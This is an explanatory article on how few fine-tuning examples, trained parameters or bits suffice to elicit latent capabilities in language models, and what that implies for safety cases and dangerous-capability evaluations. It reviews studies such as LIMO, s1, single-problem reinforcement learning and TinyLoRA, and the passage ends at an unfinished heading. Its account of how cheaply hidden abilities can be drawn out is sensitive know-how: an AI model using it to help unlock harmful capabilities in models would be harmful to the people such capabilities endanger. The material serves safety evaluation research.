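# How much data it takes to elicit a capability by fine-tuning, and what this means for safety cases

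## What does it mean to elicit a capability, and why count the data?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its ordinary answers don't always show what it can do. It may fail a test when simply asked the questions, then pass the same test after a little further training. Researchers call such an ability a latent capability. Elicitation means bringing it out through better prompts, tools or training, whereas teaching means training the model to do something it couldn't do before. The amount of training matters because it is a rough measure of how accessible the ability already was. Almost anyone who can train the model can bring out an ability that needs ten examples, while one that needs a million takes an organised project.

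This is a practical problem for people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

### How a model gets its abilities

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over terabytes of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

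Most of a model's useful ability seems to come from pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applied the same adaptation methods to a randomly initialised and a pretrained version of Olmo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The best score on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 1.1% for the randomly initialised version and 67.6% for the pretrained one.

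Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further, using the same mechanism but different data. The data are demonstrations, each pairing an input with the output a good performer would give, and training makes the model more likely to produce those outputs. Somebody has to write or collect the demonstrations, so their number is a natural measure of the effort involved.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no demonstrations. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores each one (by comparing the final answer with the correct one, or running a program against tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model must succeed occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same score and training has no basis for making one more likely than another.

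LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small added set. It works with either kind of training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA might add the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and train only their 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the original count.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models both score zero on a test of translation from English into French. The first was pretrained on a great deal of French, but it continues an English sentence in English, because that is what usually follows one in its training text. Ten translated pairs may be enough to show it what the tester wants. The second model has never seen French. It has to learn the vocabulary and grammar from the examples, and might need a million. (Both figures are illustrative.) Donoway, Joren and colleagues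 (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can start from identical performance, so comparing demonstrated behaviour alone may not distinguish them.

Donoway and colleagues also offer simplified models of learning that make such a gap plausible. In one, a learner already has *m* rules for responding and is unsure only which one applies. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could answer "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". With eight equally likely rules, its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a single example that fits only one of the rules removes all of it. In the other, a learner must see each of *K* separate items at least once before it can do the task. If the examples arrive at random, it needs about *K* ln *K* of them on average, or about 92,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Real training mixes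 the two processes. Donoway and colleagues use the models to illustrate separate effects and don't claim that neural networks obey the formulas.

Measurements on real tasks also show that the starting score is a poor guide to how much data a model will need. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 specialised tasks, using 50 to 5,000 examples per task. On some tasks accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while on others it hardly moved until the data passed some threshold and then rose steeply. Tasks with similar accuracy before training could differ widely in how much data they needed. This study compares tasks within one model, unlike the French example, which compares models on a single task.

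### The data requirement

Defining "how much data" requires a starting point, a training method and a target level of performance. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares representations, the forms in which data reach a learning algorithm, by how many samples the algorithm needs before its expected error falls to a set tolerance. This definition can be adapted to fine-tuning by replacing the representation with the model's weights and the error tolerance with a target score.

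Let *θ* be the weights at the start, *A* a training procedure, and *Dₙ* a set of *n* examples from some stated source. The procedure returns new weights *A*(*θ*, *Dₙ*), and *S* is the average score of a model with given weights over the questions that make up the task. The data requirement for a target performance *δ* is then

$$N_A(\theta,\delta)=\min\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\,S(A(\theta,D_n))\,]\ge\delta\,\}$$

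where the expectation averages over the luck of the draw, both in the examples and in the training. If no *n* reaches the target, the requirement is infinite.

Somebody worried about misuse cares less about one procedure than about the best procedure an adversary could afford. That calls for a second quantity, the minimum over all procedures whose cost stays within a budget *B*:

$$N^{*}_{B}(\theta,\delta)=\min_{A\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(A)\le B} N_A(\theta,\delta)$$

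The data budget should include the examples used to prepare the training set. If a team tries 100,000 examples and keeps the ten most effective, the budget should count all 100,000.

The answer depends on every term in the notation. The two translation models differ only in *θ*. As for the procedure, Je and Raffel trained all the weights because LoRA and similar methods can perform notably worse than full fine-tuning and are more sensitive to the choice of settings. Donoway and colleagues note that even cutting the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a tenth slows a model's progress through the same examples.

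The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. Training on random labels teaches a model nothing useful, however many there are. If good examples cover only a tenth of the question types on a test, and nothing carries over to the other types, they may close at most a tenth of the gap in the average score (assuming the types are equally common and equally hard).

The target accuracy is the easiest of these to overlook, and changing it can reverse which learner needs less data. Whitney and colleagues constructed a task in which a learner must tell whether a string of *d* bits has an odd or even number of ones in certain fixed but unknown positions. Suppose *d* = 100, and one learner sees only a bit that matches the right answer 90% of the time, while another sees the raw string. For a target of 85%, the first learner needs no examples because it can use the hint as its answer,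 while the second needs about a hundred to work out the unknown positions by algebra. For a target of 99%, the second learner needs only a few more examples, but the first can't reach the target with any amount of data.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style of response. Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well past the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never specified a level of performance. A few examples may well be enough for a high score, while the last few points take far more. That seems right, though it defends the hypothesis by turning it into a family of claims, one for each target level of performance. "The data needed to elicit a capability" has no meaning until someone specifies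 the model, the procedure, the source of the examples and the target.

### Examples, parameters, bits and compute

Researchers measure fine-tuning in four units: the number of examples, the number of parameters that training changes, bits of information, and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A label takes one bit to record if the model already gives it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the model gives it one chance in 1,024. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use bits to measure task complexity, which they define as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance, with or without access to a given model's weights. Donoway and colleagues also use bits for their measure, excess description length, which counts only information that helps with new cases.

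Whether a fine-tuning run looks small depends on the unit used to measure it. The change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can be compressed to about one bit per parameter, and some earlier researchers took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. SmolLM3 has about 3 × 10⁹ parameters, so its compressed change would be about 3 × 10⁹ bits. The GSM8K training data that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is about a hundred times smaller, at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or under four megabytes. Anyone who has the original weights can rebuild the fine-tuned model from that data, so one bit per parameter is a large overestimate of the information involved.

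The mismatch can also go the other way, since training only a hundred parameters may still take many passes over a large dataset. A reinforcement learning run on a single problem uses one example, but it takes a lot of compute if the model writes 100,000 attempts. Which unit matters depends on what is scarce for the person doing the training. Expert demonstrations of a rare skill are hard to get in any number, but for a public task with an automatic check, the examples are free and the expense is the processors.

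### What a success proves and a failure does not

If a team fine-tunes a model on 200 examples and it reaches the target, the minimum data requirement is at most 200 for any budget that covers what the team spent. The team has to make sure the score is genuine by keeping test questions out of the training examples, using enough questions to rule out luck, and repeating the run once or twice with freshly drawn examples. After that, later work may lower the bound, for instance by reaching the target with 50 examples, but it can't raise it.

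Suppose instead that the model misses the target. The team has learned that its own procedure falls short with those 200 examples. A different learning rate, better demonstrations, or reinforcement learning in place of imitation might have worked. For one fixed procedure, the team can measure the whole curve of score against *n* and so bound *N_A* from above and below. But experiments can't directly show that the minimum over all procedures is at least *n*, because they test only a few procedures.

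The published measurements are one-sided in this way. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports upper bounds on the number of parameters that elicitation requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report upper bounds in bits. Their measure, task complexity, is provably uncomputable, meaning that no general method can find the shortest program, so each program they construct gives only an upper bound on the shortest length. A fixed budget makes the list of possible procedures finite, but still far too long to search.

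Lower bounds can be proved when the problem is simple enough. In the odd-or-even task, 90 examples leave at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of positions that fit all of them, and no learner can tell from the examples which set is right. This argument works because the learner starts with no information about the positions. A pretrained model starts with an unknown amount of information about nearly everything, so the same argument can't be used for it. Failed attempts by competent people still count as evidence, and that evidence is stronger when they tried harder and used more varied methods.

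### Safety cases, and who does the fine-tuning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it could work for the most capable AI models. The developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party would review it, and a board or a regulator would decide. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

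The simplest kind of safety argument is an inability argument, which is a claim that the system cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares safety arguments to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who is unable to steal it (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness).

However, a model with a latent capability might begin to show it after a small amount of training. The setting of an inability argument therefore has to include any further training the model may undergo. Buhl and colleagues do this in their illustrative case. For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations, they allow a margin for additional training of roughly 10% of that compute, beyond which the developer must write a new case. In the notation above, this margin is a choice of *B*.

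A reasonable *B* depends on who can train the model. Evaluators fine-tune it before release as stand-ins for people who might do so later. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the adequacy of such a test comes down to how the testers' labour and skill compare with those of the people they represent. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

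Customers of a fine-tuning service send examples to the developer, who keeps the weights and runs the training. The developer can fix the procedure, limit the number of examples and reject suspicious files, so the relevant quantity is close to *N_A* for one known procedure *A*, with the customer choosing the data. When a model's weights are published, anyone who holds them can use any procedure they have the resources to run, including better ones developed later, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Redwood Research observes that a developer whose weights are secure can repeat its evaluations as methods advance and respond if the results worsen, but that no test team could plausibly substitute for the entire machine learning research community.

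## How few training examples have been enough?

The smallest numbers of training examples reported to be enough range from about a thousand down to one. The focus of these studies has shifted from how a model answers to whether it can solve hard problems.

### Changing how a model answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 80 questions and answers to make them answer sensitive questions in line with a set of written positions, for instance that beauty is subjective. They wrote the questions and hired a professional writer to compose the answers, each 40 to 340 words long. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as housing policy in San Francisco, and ten covered subjects on which the models had done badly. Raters who didn't know which model had produced which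 answer scored the results from 1 to 5 for agreement with the positions. At all eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models had higher average ratings than the originals, although 34 of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training set. Models trained on 100 passages of good neutral prose did not improve nearly as much.

Solaiman and Dennison had first fine-tuned the largest model on growing sets of answers they wrote themselves, to decide how many questions to write. The model's punctuation, its success at answering the question, and the length of its replies mostly stopped improving at around 60 samples. These measures mostly concern form, and none of them tracks agreement with the positions, so they don't support citing 60 as the number needed to change a model's values, as people sometimes do.

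In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported a similar result for general instruction-following with a model called LIMA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite it as showing that 1,000 examples are enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. This is roughly what we would expect if the model already has several ways of responding and the examples only show it which one to use.

### Competition mathematics from a thousand solutions

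A few examples seemed less likely to be enough for mathematics, where a model has to get a long chain of steps right. Developers commonly trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of solutions. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 817 hard problems, each with a long worked solution that included frequent checks of its steps. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems and is meant for strong high-school students. The abstract's lower starting figure of 6.5% is the same model's score after training on 100,000 solutions from another collection, which had made it worse.

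In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Each question came with a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also tested a method that needs no training. When the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, their software prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait", so the model continued and often corrected itself. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30.

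The table gives scores before and after training, without that trick, on AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The last row is a reinforcement learning result described below.

| Training set | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 817 solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 | 48.0 → 66.7 |
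| s1, 1,000 traces | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| One problem, with its answer | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | not listed separately | 36.0 → 73.6 | not tested |

The untrained model's AIME scores in the first two rows differ by ten points. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomised attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used the model's single most probable answer, and such differences can change a score a lot when there are only 30 problems. The gain from training is therefore between 23 and 41 points, depending on whose figures one uses, which is large even at the low end.

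*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) supports the LIMO result, reporting that Qwen2.5-32B reached 61.0% on AIME 2024 after training on the LIMO data. But it casts doubt on Ye and colleagues' explanation that careful curation made the difference. Ye and colleagues found that training on their 817 solutions gave a higher average across ten tests than training on 114,000 examples from a collection called OpenThoughts (72.8 against 58.3). In *Input-Time Scaling*, training on OpenThoughts data, which the paper labels low quality, gave the better average on four tests, at about 68 against 56 to 62 for LIMO. So it looks fairly well supported that a small set is enough, but not that the set has to be carefully curated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the s1 finding and concludes that reasoning was latent in the pretrained weights, but it presents the s1 model as its own work, so it adds no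 independent test.

### One problem and a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch, had the model write eight attempts at each copy, and used an automatic check to reward the attempts that ended in the listed answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%, and training on two gave 74.8%.

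One of the two most-used training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model already carried out nearly every step, so it clearly did not learn its algebra from this problem. The remaining step was to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, though the answer key has 12.8. In 128 attempts before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% and 12.8 in 6.3%.

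The model was solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average over six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions stayed readable and mostly right. Wang and colleagues also saw large improvements in other models, including a Llama model with three billion parameters. Almost every problem they tried, when used alone, raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were two problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

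Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers, and that format also explains a large part of the gain from the full set. When they trained the model with no reward for right answers, only a term that encourages more varied output, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, compared with the full gain of 37.6. The starting score of 36.0% evidently understated the model's ability, so much of the apparent gain from one example was not a gain in ability. Whether reinforcement learning adds any new ability is a separate dispute.

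### What the headline counts leave out

"One thousand examples" can be a lot of text. The s1 training set contains 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per example. The whole PALMS set has at most 80 × 340 = 27,200 words, perhaps 36,000 tokens, which is about as much as eight s1 examples. Training usually goes through the same data several times, and Muennighoff and colleagues went through theirs five times:

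$$1{,}000 \text{ examples}\times 4{,}700 \text{ tokens}\times 5 \text{ passes} = 23.5 \text{ million tokens}$$

This is still cheap. It took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors, or about seven processor-hours.

Preparing the training set took far more data than it contains. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. At an average of 3,600 tokens each, the traces total about 212 million tokens, 45 times the size of the set they kept. After removing faulty items, they ran two other models on the more than 50,000 remaining questions and discarded those that either model could solve. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces.

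The selection seems to have helped. Training on a random 1,000 of the traces gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, but the 95% interval for the difference from the chosen set ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so there is no clear evidence that the other 58,000 added anything. If a data budget should include everything used to prepare the training set, the s1 result took 59,029 examples rather than 1,000. That count is right for the first team to do it, but Muennighoff and colleagues then published the selected set, so anyone repeating the result now needs only the 1,000. LIMO started from an even larger pool of tens of millions of problems.

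In the single-problem result, the count of one training example leaves out the model's own attempts at the problem. Each training step used 1,024 attempts, and the model began to overfit the sail problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. With a limit of 3,072 tokens per attempt, the model may have written as many as 4.4 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues also trained on all 1,209 candidate problems for 500 steps to rank them. This preparation matters less than it did for s1, because nearly any problem would have worked.

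The same number of examples can also give different results depending on which model wrote the solutions. The Gemini model that wrote the original traces scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, well above the student's starting point. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept the same 1,000 questions but used traces from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Their paper also lists two other 32-billion-parameter models, each trained on 17,000 examples, that scored 43.3% and 63.3% on AIME 2024.

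The solutions in the training examples don't have to be correct. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 traces correct, which suggests that the student learned to reason at length and check its work often, more than it learned particular facts. Good traces may be hard to find for a capability that no available model shows. Eliciting it would then require demonstrations written by human experts, or a task whose answers can be checked automatically.

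Both 32-billion-parameter results also started from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so the counts of 817 and 1,000 examples do not include that earlier training.

Finally, the pretraining data may have included the test, or something close to it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models on grade-school problems, and suggests that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning questions that overlapped with their tests, but this doesn't remove any overlap from the pretraining data. AIME 2025 is a better check, since the exam took place after Qwen2.5 was released. The LIMO model scored 44.6% on it and the s1 model with R1 traces scored 50.0%, compared with 56.3% and 56.7% on the 2024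 exam in the same table. Much of that drop may be because the 2025 exam was harder, since R1's score also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%. Memorised test answers can't explain scores of 45% to 50% on a new exam, though training on older problems of the same type could still have helped.

### The effect of model size

These counts are specific to the models tested, and larger models generally seem to need fewer examples. Solaiman and Dennison saw the biggest improvements in their largest GPT-3 models. They speculated that the number of examples needed for a given change might fall linearly as model size grows exponentially.

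*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models became better at predicting R1's text, as measured by loss on held-out data, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse. An evaluator who tracked only the loss would therefore have misjudged the result.

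The large model's advantage seems to come from what it contained before fine-tuning, rather than from having more weights to adjust. In the same study, the 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when training adjusted only a small LoRA, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

Model size alone doesn't guarantee that a few examples will be enough, however. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 solutions. This earlier model has the same architecture and number of parameters as its successor but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, while its successor scored 57.1% and 94.8% after the same fine-tuning.

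Training on 29 demonstrations did nothing for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while training on a single problem greatly improved another model of that size. Several differences between the experiments may explain this. Wang and colleagues, who used the single problem, started with a model pretrained for mathematics, and part of its gain was a matter of format. Their method also reinforced solutions the model had written itself, whereas the 29 demonstrations were long traces from R1, which a small model may not be able to imitate usefully. This last explanation is a guess, but it seems safe to conclude that a model can fail with a few dozen examples under one procedure and succeed with only one under another. Developers also can't assume that a count measured on a small model will hold for a larger one. The evidence suggests that the larger model would usually need fewer examples, so relying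 on the small model's count would underestimate the risk.

### A useful score and the highest score

These results don't show that training stops helping after a thousand examples. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) use continued improvement to argue against the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their reasoning, performance should level off very quickly with training if the model already had the ability, and on many tasks it doesn't.

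In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues compare their models with a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples. They first list the DeepSeek model at 72.6% on AIME 2024, about 16 points above their own best result, and leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it. But a later table puts the DeepSeek model at 58.3%, hardly above the 56.7% of the s1 model trained on R1 traces, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On AIME 2025 the two models score about the same, at 49.6% and 50.0%.

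If the larger gap is the real one, the critics are right that reaching 70% takes far more data than reaching 50%, perhaps several hundred times as much. That would not contradict the finding that 1,000 examples were enough for 50%.

For judging whether a model is dangerous, the relevant target is the score at which it becomes useful for causing harm. If a model that gets half the steps right already seriously helps an attacker, the further improvement from another 800,000 examples doesn't change that judgment. If only near-perfect performance would help, because one mistake ruins the attempt, for instance, then a result like s1 doesn't show that an attacker could reach that level with few examples.

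## How few parameters or bits have been enough?

Training on a single problem limits the number of examples. Other researchers have limited the number of parameters that training can change, and have got useful results with as few as 13. Fewer parameters also mean fewer bits, and we can use bits to compare examples, parameters and prompts on one scale.

### Training a random handful of parameters

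*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses about the simplest method there is. The researchers picked a small number of a model's parameters at random and fine-tuned only those. They then compared the result with the pretrained model and with the same model after full fine-tuning. If these two score *S*₀ and *S*_full, and the model with *k* trained parameters scores *S*ₖ, the gap recovered is

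$$G(k)=\frac{S_k-S_0}{S_{\text{full}}-S_0}$$

Training 10 to 100 random parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. In a model with eight billion parameters, 10,000 would be one in 800,000.

The researchers found that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between *k* and *G*. To see what such a curve implies, suppose it runs over the logarithm of *k* and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000:

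$$G(k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.47(\log_{10}k-2)}}$$

This made-up curve gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Closing the first half of the gap takes 100 parameters, the next 31 points take 900 more, and the 14 points after that take another 9,000. The logistic pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families. It also held for reasoning models and when models could use more compute to answer.

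These figures are upper bounds, partly because the parameters were chosen at random. A well-chosen set might do the same job with fewer parameters, but it would take more bits to describe each one. Anyone with the model can regenerate a random set from a short seed, so beyond that seed only the new values need recording. With a chosen set, the position of each parameter must be recorded too. Identifying one parameter among eight billion takes about 33 bits, roughly twice the 16 bits needed to store its new value.

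To explain how ten trained parameters can do so much, the researchers suggest a simplified picture in which each parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. Ten 16-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings, far more than enough to select one of eight known rules. But 160 bits couldn't store a French vocabulary for a model that had never seen French. The researchers therefore think parameter counts may offer a way to tell elicitation from teaching.

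### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues reached even smaller counts with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA can't go very low, because its thin matrices must be as long as the sides of the matrix they modify. Even at its smallest setting, it trains about three million parameters in Llama 3 8B. TinyLoRA changes a frozen weight matrix *W* as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+U\Sigma M V^{\top},\qquad M=v_1P_1+v_2P_2+\dots+v_uP_u$$

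The matrices *U*, *Σ* and *V* come from a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest *r* directions, and Morris and colleagues used *r* = 2. Each *Pᵢ* is a fixed *r* by *r* matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, each of which scales a fixed, random mixture of the strongest directions.

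Several weight matrices can share one trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total, so the 13 numbers probably come from giving one to every 16 matrices. In a 16-bit format they take up 26 bytes, which is short enough for someone who already had the model to type in by hand.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

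How much the model improved depends on its starting score, for which the paper gives two figures. The text gives 76% for the untrained 7B model, but a later table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the 3B model. If the model started at 76% and the ceiling is 95%, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters closed 79% of the gap and supervised fine-tuning closed 37%. If it started at 88.2%, reinforcement learning closed only 41% of the gap, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about five points.

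The table takes its untrained scores from another study, by Zeng and colleagues, so the two figures may reflect different prompts or scoring rules. The 3B figure may also have ended up in the text by mistake. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the gain on GSM8K from training 13 parameters could be anything from 3 to 15 points.

A second experiment is more informative, because the models had more room to improve before training. Morris and colleagues trained three models by reinforcement learning on harder problems and averaged their scores over six mathematics tests. The percentages in brackets are the share of the gap recovered, calculated from those averages.

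| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (66%) | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (29%) | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not listed | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 59.5 |

The first and last columns of scores again come from Zeng and colleagues, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, training about a dozen parameters improved the 7B Instruct model much more than the 3B one. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, though this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

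### Few parameters, but a lot of data

None of this means that the training used little data. The GSM8K run used about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem on each of three passes:

$$7{,}500\times 4\times 3 = 90{,}000 \text{ attempts}$$

At up to 4,096 tokens per attempt, that could total 369 million tokens. For each number of parameters, Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which makes 21 runs and almost 1.9 million attempts. Repeating the work from scratch would require the problems, the answers and the processors, but someone who only wanted the resulting model would need just the original weights, the 26-byte update and the short program that applies it.

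### Why reinforcement learning did better

Morris and colleagues think the difference comes from how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains a lot that has nothing to do with getting the answer right, such as the choice of words. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict all of it, and the data doesn't mark which parts matter, so a tiny update uses much of its capacity on irrelevant detail.

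In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the rewards. Accidental features of the model's attempts vary from one attempt to the next and tend to cancel out, while features that lead to right answers are repeatedly rewarded. If the model makes *k* attempts at a problem and each is either right or wrong, the rewards carry at most *k* bits. Over the whole GSM8K run, the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

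This is a hypothesis, and another explanation is also plausible. The written solutions aren't in the model's own style, so learning to imitate them may disrupt behavior that already worked. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning might give different results if the model trained on its own outputs.

A later result makes this second explanation more plausible. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) trained TinyLoRA updates by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model gives it a training signal at every token. In mathematics, these updates earned training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did with the same number of steps. The student receives far more information this way than from one reward per answer, so the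 tiny updates should have learned poorly if the amount of information were the obstacle. It may therefore matter a great deal whose text the model learns from. However, the teacher came from the same base model as the student, so its signals may have been unusually easy to learn from.

Morris and colleagues theorize that 13 parameters can be enough because the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style has to change. In particular, learning to write longer answers may take very few parameters, and longer answers are known to improve mathematics scores.

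Morris and colleagues found that Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to match Qwen's performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Possible overlap between Qwen's pretraining data and GSM8K may explain part of this difference. If Qwen had seen similar problems with their solutions, training the 13 parameters may partly have brought back remembered answers. That would still count as elicitation, but it would be poor evidence about tasks whose solutions aren't in the pretraining data. All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other fields.

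### Turning examples, parameters and prompts into programs

Parameters are an awkward unit because they can be stored with more or less precision. In one comparison, Morris and colleagues got better scores with 32-bit parameters than with twice as many 16-bit parameters, which take up the same number of bytes. Counting bits avoids this problem and also allows comparison with methods that change no parameters.

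Task complexity, the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, is built on this idea. A task *T* consists of possible inputs, the probability of each one, possible outputs, and a rule that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, the input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. The score of a program *P* is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at target performance *δ* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

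$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights *θ* without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

A program that solves word problems without a language model has to contain everything needed to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, but one that can call a good language model might contain little more than a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a large *C*(*T_δ*) but a small *C*(*T_δ* | *θ*) once *θ* is a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the whole trade-off between program length and score rather than set a cut-off for "small", which they see no principled way to choose.

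People had argued for the hypothesis in three ways, pointing to small training sets, small parameter updates and good prompts. Each of these can become a Python program whose length anyone can measure:

- For examples, the program contains compressed training data. It unpacks the data, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the question. The model itself does the compressing, so text that it already predicts well takes up very little space.
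- For parameters, the program contains the trained values of a LoRA and adds them to the model.
- For prompts, the program contains a compressed prompt and puts it before each question.

Standard Python libraries don't count towards the length, and neither does the work of finding the program. If a team trained on a million examples to produce a tiny update, only the update would count. Task complexity therefore measures how much information someone needs to be given, which can be very different from how much work it took to discover.

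### How long the programs were

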